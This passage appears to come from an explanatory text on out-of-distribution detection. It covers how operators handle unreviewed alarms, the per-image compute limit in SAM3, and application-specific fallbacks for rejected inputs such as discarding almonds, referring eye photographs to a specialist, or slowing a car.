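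The operator also needs a rule for alarms that nobody has time to review. Suppose the staff can check 2,000 of the 5,078 alarms a day. If they choose these at random and the system accepts the rest, they stop about 33 foreign inputs a day instead of 83. If the system holds the rest instead, the backlog grows by 3,078 a day. Reviewing the most suspicious inputs first should catch more foreign inputs than random selection, but those that closely resemble known inputs would tend to stay at the end of the queue.

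Software can also run out of capacity. To limit computing time, Görnhardt and colleagues suggest that SAM3 check at most three predicted classes per image, starting with those the object detector is least confident about. The system treats all other predictions as in-distribution. This limit rarely mattered in their tests because most images had few predicted classes. On a crowded street, the system would accept some objects without checking them.

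The safe way to handle a rejected input depends on the application. An almond-sorting machine can discard every rejected item, which wastes some almonds but keeps out more of the glass. An eye clinic can send rejected photographs to a specialist, as long as the specialist has time to review them. A moving car cannot wait for a reviewer, so it needs an automatic response, such as slowing down, and a false-alarm rate low enough that it does not often brake for harmless objects such as tree trunks. If no fallback can handle the expected number of alarms, the operator can set the detector to accept a larger share of ID inputs, which also lets more OOD inputs through, or limit the service to conditions in which false alarms are rarer.
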